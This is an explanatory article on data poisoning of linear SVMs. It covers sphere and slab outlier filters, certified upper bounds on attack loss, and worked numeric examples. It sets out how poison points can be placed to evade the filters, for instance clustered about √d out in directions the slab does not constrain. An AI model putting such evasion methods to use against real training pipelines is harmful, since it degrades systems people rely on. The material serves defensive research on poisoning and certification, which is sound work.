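# Sphere and slab outlier removal and certified loss bounds for poisoned linear models

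## How added training points can damage a linear classifier

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through its training data. Many systems train on material that outsiders supply, such as product reviews or emails, so an attacker may need only a user account to add false examples. The sphere and slab filters are two early defenses that delete suspicious points before training. The sphere filter drops points that lie too far from the centroid (the average) of their class, and the slab filter drops points that lie too far along the line joining the two class centroids. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) showed how to compute an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause when such filters are in use. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) then presented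 attacks whose points pass the filters and still raise test error sharply on text data. The two results are compatible because an attack can defeat a filter on a dataset without exceeding the limit computed for that dataset. Only a loss above the limit would show that the limit, or an assumption behind it, was false.

### The learner

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input x is a list of d numbers called features. For an email, these might be the counts of each word in a vocabulary. A linear classifier has one weight per feature, collected in a vector θ. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results to get the score ⟨θ, x⟩, then predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary, which is a straight line when there are two features and a flat hyperplane when there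 are more.

The margin, y⟨θ, x⟩, is the score multiplied by the true label y. It is positive when the classifier is right, and it grows as the point moves away from the boundary on the correct side. The 0/1 error is the share of points the classifier gets wrong. Users care about this error, but it is awkward to minimize directly because it jumps whenever the boundary crosses a point. Training procedures instead minimize a convex substitute, which here is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩).

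For θ = (2, −1), the point x = (1, 0.5) with label +1 has a score of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Its margin exceeds 1, so its hinge loss is zero. The point (0.5, 0.6) with the same label has a score of 0.4. The classifier gets it right, but the margin is below 1, so the loss is 0.6. If its label were −1, the margin would be −0.4 and the loss 1.4. A wrong prediction always has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is never smaller than the 0/1 error. The hinge loss also has no upper limit, because it keeps growing as a point moves farther onto the wrong side of the decision boundary.

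A support vector machine (SVM) picks the θ that minimizes the average hinge loss over the training set plus a regularization penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², on the size of the weights. The penalty discourages the SVM from using large weights to fit peculiarities of the training set, and the constant λ sets its strength. This method assumes that training data and future data come from the same distribution, so that a low loss on one implies a low loss on the other. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this the stationarity assumption in *The security of machine learning*. An attacker who controls even some of the training data can break it.

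### The game between attacker and defender

Steinhardt and colleagues set the problem up as a game with three steps.

1. A clean training set of n points comes from the true distribution.
2. The attacker looks at the clean data and adds εn poison points, choosing both the features and the label of each.
3. The defender receives the mixture with no indication of which points are which, deletes the ones that a filter rejects, and trains on the rest.

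The defender wants a low loss on fresh data from the true distribution, and the attacker wants a high one. The poisoned fraction ε is the ratio of poison points to clean ones, so ε = 0.03 means three added points for every hundred clean ones.

The attacker in this game knows the clean training data, the filter and the training method. Real attackers will usually know less. Steinhardt and colleagues defend the assumption with Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. They add that a determined attacker can often reverse-engineer the details. Barreno and colleagues prefer to err toward overestimating the attacker, as is common practice in computer security. Lacking the training data may not be much of an obstacle either, since the attacker could draw a surrogate training set from the same source, as Biggio, Nelson and Laskov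 (2012) point out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*.

Koh and colleagues go further and let the attacker see the test set. Their example is an attacker who wants a fake-news classifier to accept every page from a certain web domain. The attacker chooses the test cases, and the defender cannot know them in advance. A loss limit that holds against a fully informed attacker also holds against one who knows less, but a successful attack that uses full information is weaker evidence of what an outsider could do.

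The attacker may add points but may not alter or remove the clean ones. This fits companies that constantly take in new reviews or insurance claims, where changing stored records would require breaking into the system first. Biggio and colleagues give the example of malware collections, which often grow through public web repositories and honeypots (decoy machines meant to attract attacks). *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) studies a different attacker, who rewrites a limited number of existing points, such as the records from a hospital's medical devices that have a known vulnerability. This attacker removes good data as well as adding bad data, so results for added points do not automatically carry over. Assuming that the attacker can choose labels freely can also overstate the attacker's power. Barreno and colleagues note that when people label the training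 data carefully by hand, it is sometimes safe to assume that the attacker cannot choose the label.

The game, filters and limits described here concern indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise the average test error and so amount to a denial of service. A targeted attack is aimed at particular inputs, and a backdoor attack plants a trigger during training so that the model misbehaves when the trigger appears. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same three categories.

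### Why training without a filter fails

Suppose the defender trains without the filter on 100 clean points with a single feature. Fifty are at x = 1 with label +1, and 50 are at x = −1 with label −1, so any positive weight classifies them all correctly. Now the attacker adds one point at x = 200 with label −1. If the learner raises the weight from zero by a small amount δ, the hinge loss on the clean points falls by 100δ in total, but the loss on the poison point rises by 200δ. Lowering the weight below zero instead reduces the total loss, and because the hinge loss is convex, no larger positive weight can do better than zero. The trained weight is therefore negative, and the classifier gets every clean point wrong. Regularization can shrink the weight but cannot restore its sign, because the penalty has zero slope at a weight of zero.

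The same reasoning works with any number of features. Starting from θ = 0, where every margin is zero, the total hinge loss falls fastest in the direction

g = Σ yᵢxᵢ,

where the sum runs over all training points, clean and poisoned. Since the training objective is convex, the θ that minimizes it must have a positive inner product with g (unless g is zero). The poison point contributes one term to this sum, and without a filter the attacker can make that term any vector whatever. In particular the attacker can make g point directly against the weight vector that the clean data alone would have produced. The trained weights then lie more than 90 degrees away from the ones the defender wanted. One point is enough for this however large n is, although it has to outweigh the combined pull of the clean data and so may need to sit very far out.

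Steinhardt and colleagues call a defender who trains on all the data "doomed to failure", because a single poison point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. The two works they cite for this prove related but different results. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, show that a teacher needs one example to make an SVM adopt any chosen decision boundary, or two if the SVM has a bias term, a constant added to the score. But their teacher builds the whole training set, with no clean data to counteract the chosen examples. Park and colleagues prove that SVMs, and linear classifiers with convex losses generally, fall short of the best worst-case resilience a linear classifier can have, but their attacker tampers with existing points. The argument from g covers one point added to clean data and shows that the attacker's power comes from distance.

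### Data sanitization before 2017

The natural remedy is to find and remove suspicious training points. The 2017 and 2018 papers both call this data sanitization and credit it to *Casting out Demons*, a 2008 network security paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues. The learner in that paper is an anomaly detector, which builds a model of normal traffic and raises an alarm at anything unlike it. If the training traffic already contains attacks, the detector learns to treat them as normal.

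Cretu and colleagues cut 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. The models then voted on every packet in a further 100 hours, and the final detector trained only on packets that few of them had flagged. For a detector named Anagram, this raised the share of attack packets caught in later traffic from 0% to 100% on all three hosts tested, with false alarms on at most 0.34% of packets. The method relies on each attack being confined to a short period, so that most slices are free of it. When the researchers put the same attack packet into every slice and into the later training traffic, detection fell to between 29% and 38%. To repair this, they proposed that separate sites exchange their models of abnormal traffic. The failure is more relevant here than the success, because an attacker who knows how the voting works would spread the poison out on purpose.

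Also in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter. Their attacker sends emails filled with ordinary vocabulary. The attacker cannot choose the labels, and every attack email enters training as spam, so the filter learns to treat everyday words as signs of spam. Using 90,000 common words from Usenet newsgroups, an attacker who controlled 1% of a 10,000-message training set made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

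The proposed defense, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each incoming message for harm. It draws a training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50, trains once with the new message and once without it, and counts how many more validation messages are misclassified when the new message is included. After five such trials, it discards the message if the average harm is large. In a small experiment, this caught all the dictionary emails and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and ordinary spam by at most 4.4, so a simple threshold separated them. The defense failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, because the damage did not show up on the validation messages. It also tests messages one at a time, so it might well miss poisoned messages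 that do harm only in quantity.

Biggio and colleagues studied this problem in SVMs in 2012. Their attack starts from a copy of a clean point with its label flipped. It then shifts the features step by step in whichever direction most increases the hinge loss on a held-out validation set, recomputing the SVM after each step. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, adding a single image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20% in the runs they display. Flipping a label without moving the point raised the error much less. The results varied considerably between runs, which the researchers attributed to the small samples.

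In that paper's experiments on a linear SVM, the validation loss kept rising as the attack point moved outward, so the researchers had to cap how far it could go. In a two-dimensional test, the point moved all the way to a corner of the allowed box. These experiments included no defense, and the obvious one to try is filtering out points by distance. But Steinhardt and colleagues argue that the space of possible attacks is nearly limitless, so a defense that stops every known attack may still fail against a cleverer one. They wanted a limit on the loss that covered all attacks at once.

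### The four datasets

The 2017 and 2018 papers test their filters and attacks on the same four two-class problems. The sizes and error rates below come from Koh and colleagues, and the error rates are for an SVM trained only on the clean data. The last column gives the number of added points at ε = 0.03, which is 0.03 times the number of clean training points.

| Dataset | Task | Clean training points (n) | Features (d) | Clean test error | Poison points at ε = 0.03 |
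|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | Handwritten 1 or 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | 390 |
| Dogfish | Photograph of a dog or a fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 54 |
| Enron | Spam or legitimate email | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 124 |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film review | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 750 |

The 2017 paper gives the number of Enron features as 5,166. The datasets differ in the type of features as well as the number. MNIST-1-7 uses pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. Dogfish uses outputs of the Inception-v3 neural network, which may take any real value. Enron and IMDB use word counts, which must be non-negative whole numbers. An attacker on text must therefore submit points that could be the word counts of some document, though the document need not make grammatical sense.

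MNIST-1-7 has about 17 training points for every feature, and a linear boundary separates its classes easily. Dogfish and Enron have roughly as many features as points, and Koh and colleagues note that this may let an attacker exploit overfitting. IMDB has more than three times as many features as points, and even without poison the SVM misclassifies about one review in eight.

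## What the sphere and slab filters remove and what they let through

A few added points can overwhelm many clean ones by lying far from them, so both filters limit how far a training point may lie from the centroid of its labelled class. Koh and colleagues explain that poison resembling clean data will hardly change the model, so an attacker wants points that look different, and a defender can remove those options by deleting the most unusual points. The sphere and slab filters use different measures of how unusual a point is.

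### The two rules

Write μ_y for the centroid of the class with label y, and μ_−y for the centroid of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a labelled point (x, y) if

‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance and r_y is a radius that the defender chooses for each class. Positive points must lie in a ball around the positive centroid, and negative points in a ball around the negative one. Koh and colleagues call this the L2 defense.

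The slab filter keeps the point if

|⟨x − μ_y, μ_y − μ_−y⟩| ≤ s_y.

The inner product depends only on the component of the displacement x − μ_y along the line joining the two centroids. Points that pass lie between two parallel hyperplanes perpendicular to that line, one on each side of μ_y. Because of the absolute value, the rule limits displacement both towards and away from the other class.

The vector μ_y − μ_−y in this formula is not scaled to unit length, so the slab score is the distance along the line multiplied by the distance between the centroids. A point can therefore move along the line by at most s_y divided by the distance between the centroids, and s_y is hard to interpret without knowing that distance. For example, a threshold of 8 allows a movement of 2 when the centroids are 4 apart, but only 1 when they are 8 apart.

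Koh and colleagues note that the sphere treats all dimensions equally, whereas the slab treats the line between the class centroids as the only relevant dimension. That line is a sensible choice because the classes differ along it on average, so a positive label on a point far towards the negative side contradicts the clean data most directly.

The geometry is simplest when the filter uses the true centroids, as the oracle filters of Steinhardt and colleagues do. If the defender must estimate the centroids from the training data, the attacker may be able to move them.

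### Setting the thresholds

Neither r_y nor s_y has a natural scale, so defenders usually choose what share of each class to delete and set the threshold so that this share of the points scores above it. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the filters with cutoffs at the 70th percentile of the clean data, which removes 30% of it. Koh and colleagues test their attacks against a milder rule that removes 5% of each class. The missing scale factor in the slab formula doesn't matter under either rule, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

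A rule of this kind deletes a fixed share of the points even if none are poisoned. Suppose a training set has 100 clean points and 3 poison points, and the filter removes the 5% with the highest scores, or about five points. If the poison points score highest, the filter deletes all three and about two clean points. An attacker who knows the rule will instead aim for scores just below the cutoff, so that the filter deletes about five clean points and no poison.

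A defender can also require points to pass both filters, as Steinhardt and colleagues do in their experiments. If each filter alone removes 5% of a class, the two together remove between 5% and 10%, depending on how many of the same points they remove. Koh and colleagues run the filters separately but build their poison to pass both, because a real attacker may not know which one the defender will use.

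### A two-dimensional example

In this example, the positive centroid is at (2, 0), the negative centroid is at (−2, 0), and both classes have r = 3 and s = 8. The centroids are 4 apart, so the slab filter keeps points within 8/4 = 2 of their class centroid along the horizontal axis. Positive points must therefore have a first coordinate between 0 and 4, and negative points one between −4 and 0. The table applies both filters to some points with a positive label.

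| Point, labelled +1 | Distance from (2, 0) | Slab score | Sphere | Slab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | 3 | 12 | keeps | deletes |
| (2, 50) | 50 | 0 | deletes | keeps |
| (4.5, 0) | 2.5 | 10 | keeps | deletes |
| (0, √5) | 3 | 8 | keeps | keeps |
| (0, −√5) | 3 | 8 | keeps | keeps |

The sphere accepts the point (−1, 0) with a positive label, even though the point is three quarters of the way to the negative centroid. It permits a movement of 3 in every direction, including the most damaging one. A smaller radius would help, but it would also delete more clean points. Suppose each class is Gaussian with a variance of 1 in each feature. To keep positive points from crossing the vertical axis, the sphere needs a radius of 2, which deletes 13.5% of the clean points. The slab achieves the same with s = 8 and deletes 4.6%.

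The slab has the opposite weakness. It measures distance only along the line between the centroids, so it accepts (2, 50) and would accept (2, 5,000,000). The extra height doesn't help an attacker against a classifier that uses only the first feature, because the point's score is the same at any height. But features often help in combination even when the class averages differ on only one of them, and a good classifier then puts some weight on the second feature too. A distant point with the wrong label can cause an enormous loss for that classifier, and training will reduce the loss by removing the weight on the second feature.

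With both filters in place, the positive region is a disc with a slice cut off each side. The attacker can still place poison at the corners (0, √5) and (0, −√5), about 2.24 from the midpoint between the classes. The loss this poison can cause depends on the direction of the weight vector.

Koh and colleagues regard the sphere as essential because it limits distance in every direction. In their experiments, adding the slab lowered the test error under attack by a few percentage points on each dataset. With 1% poison, one of their attacks reached 8% error on Dogfish without the slab and 5% with it. On MNIST-1-7, the same attack reached 4% error without the slab and had no appreciable effect with it.

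### Why the permitted region is convex

A region is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. For a fixed label, the points that pass both filters form such a region. Take two permitted positive points a and b, and any point c = ta + (1 − t)b between them, with t from 0 to 1. By the triangle inequality,

‖c − μ₊‖ ≤ t‖a − μ₊‖ + (1 − t)‖b − μ₊‖ ≤ r₊,

so c passes the sphere filter. The slab score is the absolute value of a linear function of the displacement and obeys the same inequality, so c passes the slab as well. The proof works for each label separately, because a positive and a negative point have no meaningful average.

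Because the filters permit a convex set of points for each label, an attacker can replace several permitted points with the same label by copies of their average, and the filters will accept the copies too. Convexity also makes it easy to find the permitted point on which a given classifier has the highest loss. The hinge loss grows as the margin y⟨θ, x⟩ falls, so this point can be found by minimizing a linear function over a convex region, once for each label. Standard optimization software does this quickly, and a defender can use the same calculation to measure the danger from poisoned points.

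The argument assumes that the centroids and thresholds stay fixed and that features can vary continuously. It still applies when pixel values are restricted to between 0 and 1, because that constraint is convex. Word counts in emails violate the continuity assumption because they must be whole numbers.

### What happens with thousands of features

The sphere leaves the attacker little room in two dimensions but a great deal when there are many features, because the clean points then lie far from their centroid. Suppose again that each class is Gaussian, with independent features that each have a variance of 1. The squared distance from a clean point to its centroid is a sum of d squared deviations that average 1 each, so it averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d). For d = 10,000, the squared distance is 10,000 give or take 141, so the distance is 100 give or take 0.7. Nearly all the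 clean points lie in this thin shell, and a sphere that keeps them must have a radius of about 100.

| Features (d) | Radius that removes 5% | Radius that removes 30% | Shift in overall mean from 3% poison at the 5% radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 101.2 | 100.4 | 2.9 |

A stricter cutoff hardly helps at 10,000 features. Raising the share of points removed from 5% to 30% shrinks the radius by less than 1%. Reducing the radius to 99 would remove about 92% of the clean points.

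If the two centroids are 4 apart, as in the two-dimensional example, the slab still works along the line between them. Clean points vary by only about 1 along that line, so s = 8 again keeps 95% of them. But the attacker can pick a direction from the 9,999 dimensions at right angles to the line and place every poison point about 100 from the centroid in that direction. Each poison point is then no farther out than a typical clean point and passes both filters. With 3 poison points for every 100 clean ones, the overall mean shifts by 3/103 × 100, or about 2.9, which is more than the distance of 2 between each class centroid and the midpoint between the classes.

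The poison points do damage because they all lie in the same direction. If the attacker added 300 poison points to 10,000 clean points, at the same distance but in random directions, their effects would largely cancel and the mean would shift by about 0.17.

This problem also arises in robust mean estimation, where the goal is to estimate the mean of a distribution after an adversary has corrupted some of the sample. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* uses the Gaussian shell as its basic example. Deleting points more than 10√d from the coordinate-wise median removes the extreme outliers and very few clean points. Little else can be safely deleted, because a clean point is as likely as an outlier to lie √d from the mean. A fraction ε of outliers can therefore shift the estimated mean by an amount proportional to ε√d.

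The sphere filter is weak even when its centroid is the true mean, so poor centroid estimates are not the only cause. In the University of Washington lecture notes *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025), the defender can measure distances from the true mean. With d features, the cutoff must still be at least a constant multiple of √d, and the error still grows as ε√d. Better estimators have an error proportional to ε, whatever the number of features.

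Researchers in this field still prune by distance, but only as a preliminary step. In *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2016) compare all pairs of points and delete any point that is too far from more than a small share of the others. If the clean points are as closely grouped as assumed, this removes none of them and leaves every remaining point within about √d of the mean, up to a logarithmic factor. The main algorithm then handles the remaining outliers. A cluster of outliers √d from the mean has also become a standard test, and *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) includes one among its simulated attacks.

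Checking for directions of unusually high variance would expose such a cluster, even though no single point looks strange and a distance filter cannot detect it. In the example above, the poison raises the variance along its chosen direction from 1 to more than 280.

A shift in the mean does not necessarily raise classification error. Suppose all the poison has a positive label and lies 100 units away in one perpendicular direction. An SVM needs a weight of only 0.01 in that direction to give these points a margin of 1 and a hinge loss of zero, and such a small weight would barely affect its predictions on clean data. The attacker does better against a classifier that already relies on perpendicular directions, by placing points where those weights give the wrong answer. An SVM with more features than training points is likely to rely on them, because its weight vector is a weighted sum of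 training points, each with a large perpendicular component.

Koh and colleagues therefore claim only that the √d result aligns with their experiments, in which a small share of poison often sufficed. The Gaussian figures also do not apply directly to real data. The radius generally depends on the total variance across all features, which equals d only when each feature has a variance of 1, and many features of real data vary much less than that. The danger comes from features that add to the total variance, and so enlarge the sphere, without moving the class centroids apart. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that the many irrelevant words in film reviews have this effect.

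### Which clean points the filters delete

Filtering also removes some clean data. In the two-dimensional example with Gaussian classes, the sphere removes 1.1% of the clean points and the slab removes 4.6%. Half of the clean points removed by the slab lie beyond the centroid, on the side away from the other class. Removing these has little effect on an SVM, because they are well on the correct side of the boundary and have zero or very low loss.

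The other half have crossed the vertical axis, which is the best possible decision boundary in this example, so they are exactly the clean points that the best classifier gets wrong. Without them, the training data look perfectly separable, but about 2.3% of future points will still fall on the wrong side. A defender who judges the classifier by its error on the filtered data will therefore underestimate its error on future points.

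The sphere can also remove a rare subtype of a class. If 95% of a class forms one cluster and the other 5% lies far from it, a filter that removes the farthest 5% could delete the whole subtype. The learner would then have no examples of a subtype that users keep submitting. In text data represented as raw word counts, long documents tend to lie farther from the centroid than short ones, so the sphere is more likely to remove them. Steinhardt and colleagues recognize this risk. Their analysis lets the defender train on all the clean data, which they consider reasonable as long as the filter is not aggressive enough to remove important points. An attacker might also place poison so that the filter discards especially useful clean points. Koh and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it out of their attacks.

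*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) measured the trade-off for a logistic regression model that updates after each new example. One example in ten came from the attacker, who could not influence the centroids. The paper tested thresholds that kept 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the clean data. The error was usually lowest at 70% or 90%. Stricter filters discarded too much of the data the model needed for learning, and looser ones let the poison take effect quickly.

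The slab was the strongest defense in these experiments. In a related test where the attacker tried to push the model towards a chosen target, the slab resisted every attack even when it kept 70% to 80% of the clean data. The same paper's theory helps explain why. A simple attack succeeds quickly whenever the permitted region has the origin (the input with every feature at zero) in its interior, because the attacker can then use small steps in any direction. A sphere contains the origin once its radius exceeds the distance between the centroid and the origin. In the 10,000-feature example with the origin midway between the classes, the radius is about 100 and that distance is 2, so no usable sphere can exclude the origin. The slab excludes it at any threshold below 8, while still keeping close to 95% of the clean points.

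These results probably overstate how well the slab would work for a text filter. The attacker in that test aimed for the exact reverse of the clean model, which means pushing roughly along the line that the slab constrains. Wang and colleagues also reduced each IMDB review to 100 features, which leaves far fewer perpendicular directions to exploit than the full word counts do.

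## An upper bound on the loss any permitted poison can cause

Experiments like those of Wang and colleagues cover only particular attacks. To bound the loss from every attack, Steinhardt and colleagues begin with a fixed filter, one whose centroids and thresholds the poison cannot influence. The feasible set F contains every labelled point this filter would keep, and the attacker may place εn poison points anywhere in F.

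### From test loss to training loss

Poison affects the test loss only by changing the weights that the defender learns, so a direct search for the best attack would have to retrain the classifier for every set of poison points it considers. Koh and colleagues note that such problems, with a minimization inside a maximization, are generally intractable. The 2017 paper avoids this difficulty by replacing the test loss with the training loss. The defender already tries to minimize the training loss, so if the attacker tries to maximize it, the two are playing a much simpler game.

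Let ℓ(θ; x, y) be the hinge loss on one point and L(θ; S) the total hinge loss on a set of points S. Let C be the clean data, P the poison, and θ̂ the weights the defender learns. The argument has three steps.

1. The test loss of θ̂ is close to its average loss on the clean training points, (1/n) L(θ̂; C).
2. That average is at most (1/n) L(θ̂; C ∪ P), because adding the poison points adds losses that are never negative.
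3. If the filter deletes no important clean points, θ̂ comes close to minimizing the loss on C ∪ P, so the quantity in step 2 is at most about M.

Here M is the minimax loss,

M = max over P in F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; C ∪ P).

It is the largest training loss that permitted poison can cause after the learner has minimized that loss. Points outside F don't enter the definition because the filter deletes them before training. Steinhardt and colleagues also limit the length of the weight vector, ‖θ‖, to at most ρ, which serves the same purpose as the SVM's penalty on large weights.

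The inequality in step 2 holds for any nonnegative loss, but the other two steps are approximations, and either can fail.

### How close the clean loss is to the test loss

The clean loss and the test loss must be close for every allowed θ at once, a property statisticians call uniform convergence. A large random sample usually resembles its source, but this is not enough because the attacker sees the clean points before choosing the poison and could steer the learner towards a θ for which the clean sample is misleading.

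Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, supply the result that supports this step. Suppose no input is longer than R and no weight vector is longer than ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the clean sample, every allowed θ satisfies

test loss ≤ (1/n) L(θ; C) + 2Rρ/√n + (1 + Rρ) √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Kakade and colleagues have Rρ instead of 1 + Rρ in the last term, but the theorem they apply requires an upper bound on the loss, and the hinge loss can reach 1 + Rρ. They prove only that the test loss is not much higher than the training loss. Steinhardt and colleagues quote the result as holding in both directions, but an upper bound on the test loss uses only the direction that was proved.

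The allowance shrinks slowly as the sample grows. With R = 2, ρ = 1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 clean points, it is 0.077, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 590,000 points. In the worked example below, the whole bound is only 0.03. Steinhardt and colleagues use the theorem to justify the approximation but leave the allowance out of the number they compute, so it is an approximate upper bound on the test loss. A reviewer of their paper thought that using training loss in place of test loss was its most important simplifying assumption, but an acceptable one.

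The number of features does not appear in the formula, but it can affect the bound through R, since long documents represented by raw word counts are long vectors. Koh and colleagues note that the approximation depends on a sufficiently large training set and suitable regularization. It is probably least reliable on IMDB of the four datasets, because a weakly regularized linear model with many more features than reviews can fit the training reviews far better than it predicts new ones.

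### What deleting clean points does to the bound

The defender trains on the clean points that the filter keeps, whereas M includes all of them. A short argument shows how much this can matter. The weights θ̂ minimize the loss on the surviving points, clean and poisoned. That minimum is at most nM, because taking clean points out of the training set can only lower it. So the loss of θ̂ on the surviving clean points is also at most nM. Adding back the deleted ones gives

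(1/n) L(θ̂; C) ≤ M + (1/n) × (total loss of θ̂ on the deleted clean points).

If the filter deletes 5% of the clean data and θ̂ has an average loss of 0.4 on those points, the last term is 0.02. If it deletes 30% with the same average loss, the term is 0.12. The defender can't compute this term in advance for every attack, because the attacker influences θ̂ and could choose poison that raises its loss on the deleted points. Steinhardt and colleagues treat the term as negligible, which seems safer for a filter that removes a few extreme points than for one that removes nearly a third of the data.

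### Reversing the order of play

M still has a minimization inside a maximization, because the attacker moves first and the learner responds. Suppose the order were reversed, and the defender had to announce θ before the attacker chose the poison. The attacker's problem would then be easy. With θ fixed, the training loss is a plain sum, and each poison point adds its own loss without affecting the others. The attacker should find the permitted point with the highest loss and put all εn copies there. The resulting training loss is

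U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; C) + ε × max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

U(θ) is an upper bound on M for any θ the defender announces. For any permitted poison set P, a learner who trains on C ∪ P reaches a training loss no higher than that of θ, which is at most U(θ). Therefore M ≤ U(θ). The proof doesn't require the loss to be convex or θ to be a good classifier. A defender who stops the search for θ early still gets a valid bound, though a looser one.

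Setting θ = 0 gives the crudest bound. Every point then has a loss of 1, so U(0) = 1 + ε, and M cannot exceed this even without a filter. An average hinge loss of 1 is compatible with a wrong prediction on every point, so a bound is useful only when it is below 1. For example, a bound of 0.05 means that the classifier gets at most 5% of inputs wrong, subject to the two approximations.

The SVM in the experiments penalizes large weights instead of setting a strict limit on their length. Koh and colleagues give the corresponding version of U, which adds the term (λ(1 + ε)/2)‖θ‖². The factor 1 + ε appears because the SVM averages its loss over (1 + ε)n points, while U divides by n. The added term is never negative, so this version of U is still an upper bound on the clean loss.

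### Finding the worst permitted point

To compute U(θ), the defender has to find the point in F with the highest hinge loss, the convex search from the last section. Steinhardt and colleagues solve a quadratic program, a standard type of optimization problem, for each label and keep the point with the higher loss. The program is quadratic because the sphere puts a quadratic constraint on x.

When the features have no other constraints, one can work out the answer by hand. Let h be the distance that the slab allows along the line between the centroids, which is s_y divided by the distance between them. Split θ into a part θ∥ along that line and a part θ⊥ at right angles to it. If the sphere were the only filter, the worst point would lie at distance r_y from the centroid in the direction that lowers the margin fastest, and its loss would be

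1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + r_y‖θ‖.

If that point lies outside the slab, the worst point that passes both filters is on the edge where the sphere and slab meet. Its loss is

1 − y⟨θ, μ_y⟩ + h‖θ∥‖ + √(r_y² − h²) ‖θ⊥‖.

(If either expression is negative, the loss is zero.)

In the two-dimensional example from the last section, the centroids are at (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with r = 3 and s = 8, so h = 2. Suppose all the clean points sit exactly at their class centroids and ε = 0.03. The weights θ = (0.5, 0.3), which have length 0.583, give every clean point a margin of 1, so the clean loss is zero. With the sphere alone, the worst permitted loss is 1 − 1 + 3 × 0.583 = 1.749. The point with that loss lies 2.57 from its centroid, measured along the line between the centroids, but the slab allows only 2. With both filters, the worst positive point is (0, −√5), and its loss is 1 − 1 + 2 × 0.5 + √5 × 0.3 = 1.671.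 Since the clean loss is zero, U = 0.03 × 1.671 = 0.050.

| θ | Clean loss | Worst loss, sphere only | U, sphere only | Worst loss, both filters | U, both filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.030 | 1 | 1.030 |
| (0.5, 0.3) | 0 | 1.749 | 0.052 | 1.671 | 0.050 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.030 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.060 | 1 | 0.030 |

Every number in the two U columns is a valid bound for its filter, and the defender may quote the smallest. Removing the weight on the second feature lowers the bound because the attacker can no longer increase the loss by moving a point up or down. Doubling the weight on the first feature raises the bound under the sphere alone, because the sphere lets a positive point cross the vertical axis to (−1, 0). With the slab added, positive points cannot cross the axis, so the extra weight does not raise the bound.

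By the same formula, a large number of features weakens the bound. In the 10,000-feature example with Gaussian classes, the sphere that removes 5% of the clean points has a radius of 101.2, and h is still 2. If θ has a first weight of 0.5 and a perpendicular part of length 0.3, the worst permitted loss is about 31. Three percent of that is 0.94, so the bound is close to useless. If the perpendicular part has length 0.01, the worst loss is about 2 and contributes only 0.06. The defender gets a low bound only if some classifier has a low clean loss and almost no weight in the directions that the slab does not constrain.

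### Computing a bound and an attack together

Steinhardt and colleagues use gradient descent to find a θ with a small U(θ), repeatedly changing the weights slightly in the direction that lowers U fastest. Their Algorithm 1 starts with θ = 0 and an empty list of poison points, then repeats these operations εn times.

1. Find the permitted point with the highest loss under the current θ.
2. Compute U(θ) and record it as the best bound, U\*, if it is lower than every earlier value.
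3. Take a gradient step, and scale θ back to length ρ if it has become too long.
4. Add the point from operation 1 to the list.

When the algorithm finishes, U\* is the certificate and the list is the candidate attack. The algorithm does not need to retrain the classifier, and the only heavy computation in each round is the quadratic program and one pass over the clean data.

For the hinge loss, each clean point with a margin below 1 contributes yx to the gradient step on θ with weight 1/n, and the worst permitted point contributes its own yx with weight ε. Clean points with a margin above 1 contribute nothing.

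For a run on the two-dimensional example, take 200 clean points, half in each class. At ε = 0.03 the attacker has six poison points, so there are six rounds. The step size is 0.1, and whenever several points tie for the worst, the solver picks (0, √5) with a positive label. (Plain gradient steps are enough here, and the weights stay short enough that any limit ρ of 1 or more never applies.)

| Round | θ | Clean loss | Worst permitted loss | U(θ) | Stored point, labelled +1 |
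|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.0300 | (0, √5) |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.007) | 0.6 | 1.015 | 0.6305 | (0, −√5) |
| 3 | (0.4, 0) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2300 | (0, √5) |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.007) | 0 | 1.015 | 0.0305 | (0, −√5) |
| 5 | (0.6, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.0300 | (0, √5) |
| 6 | (0.6, 0.007) | 0 | 1.015 | 0.0305 | (0, −√5) |

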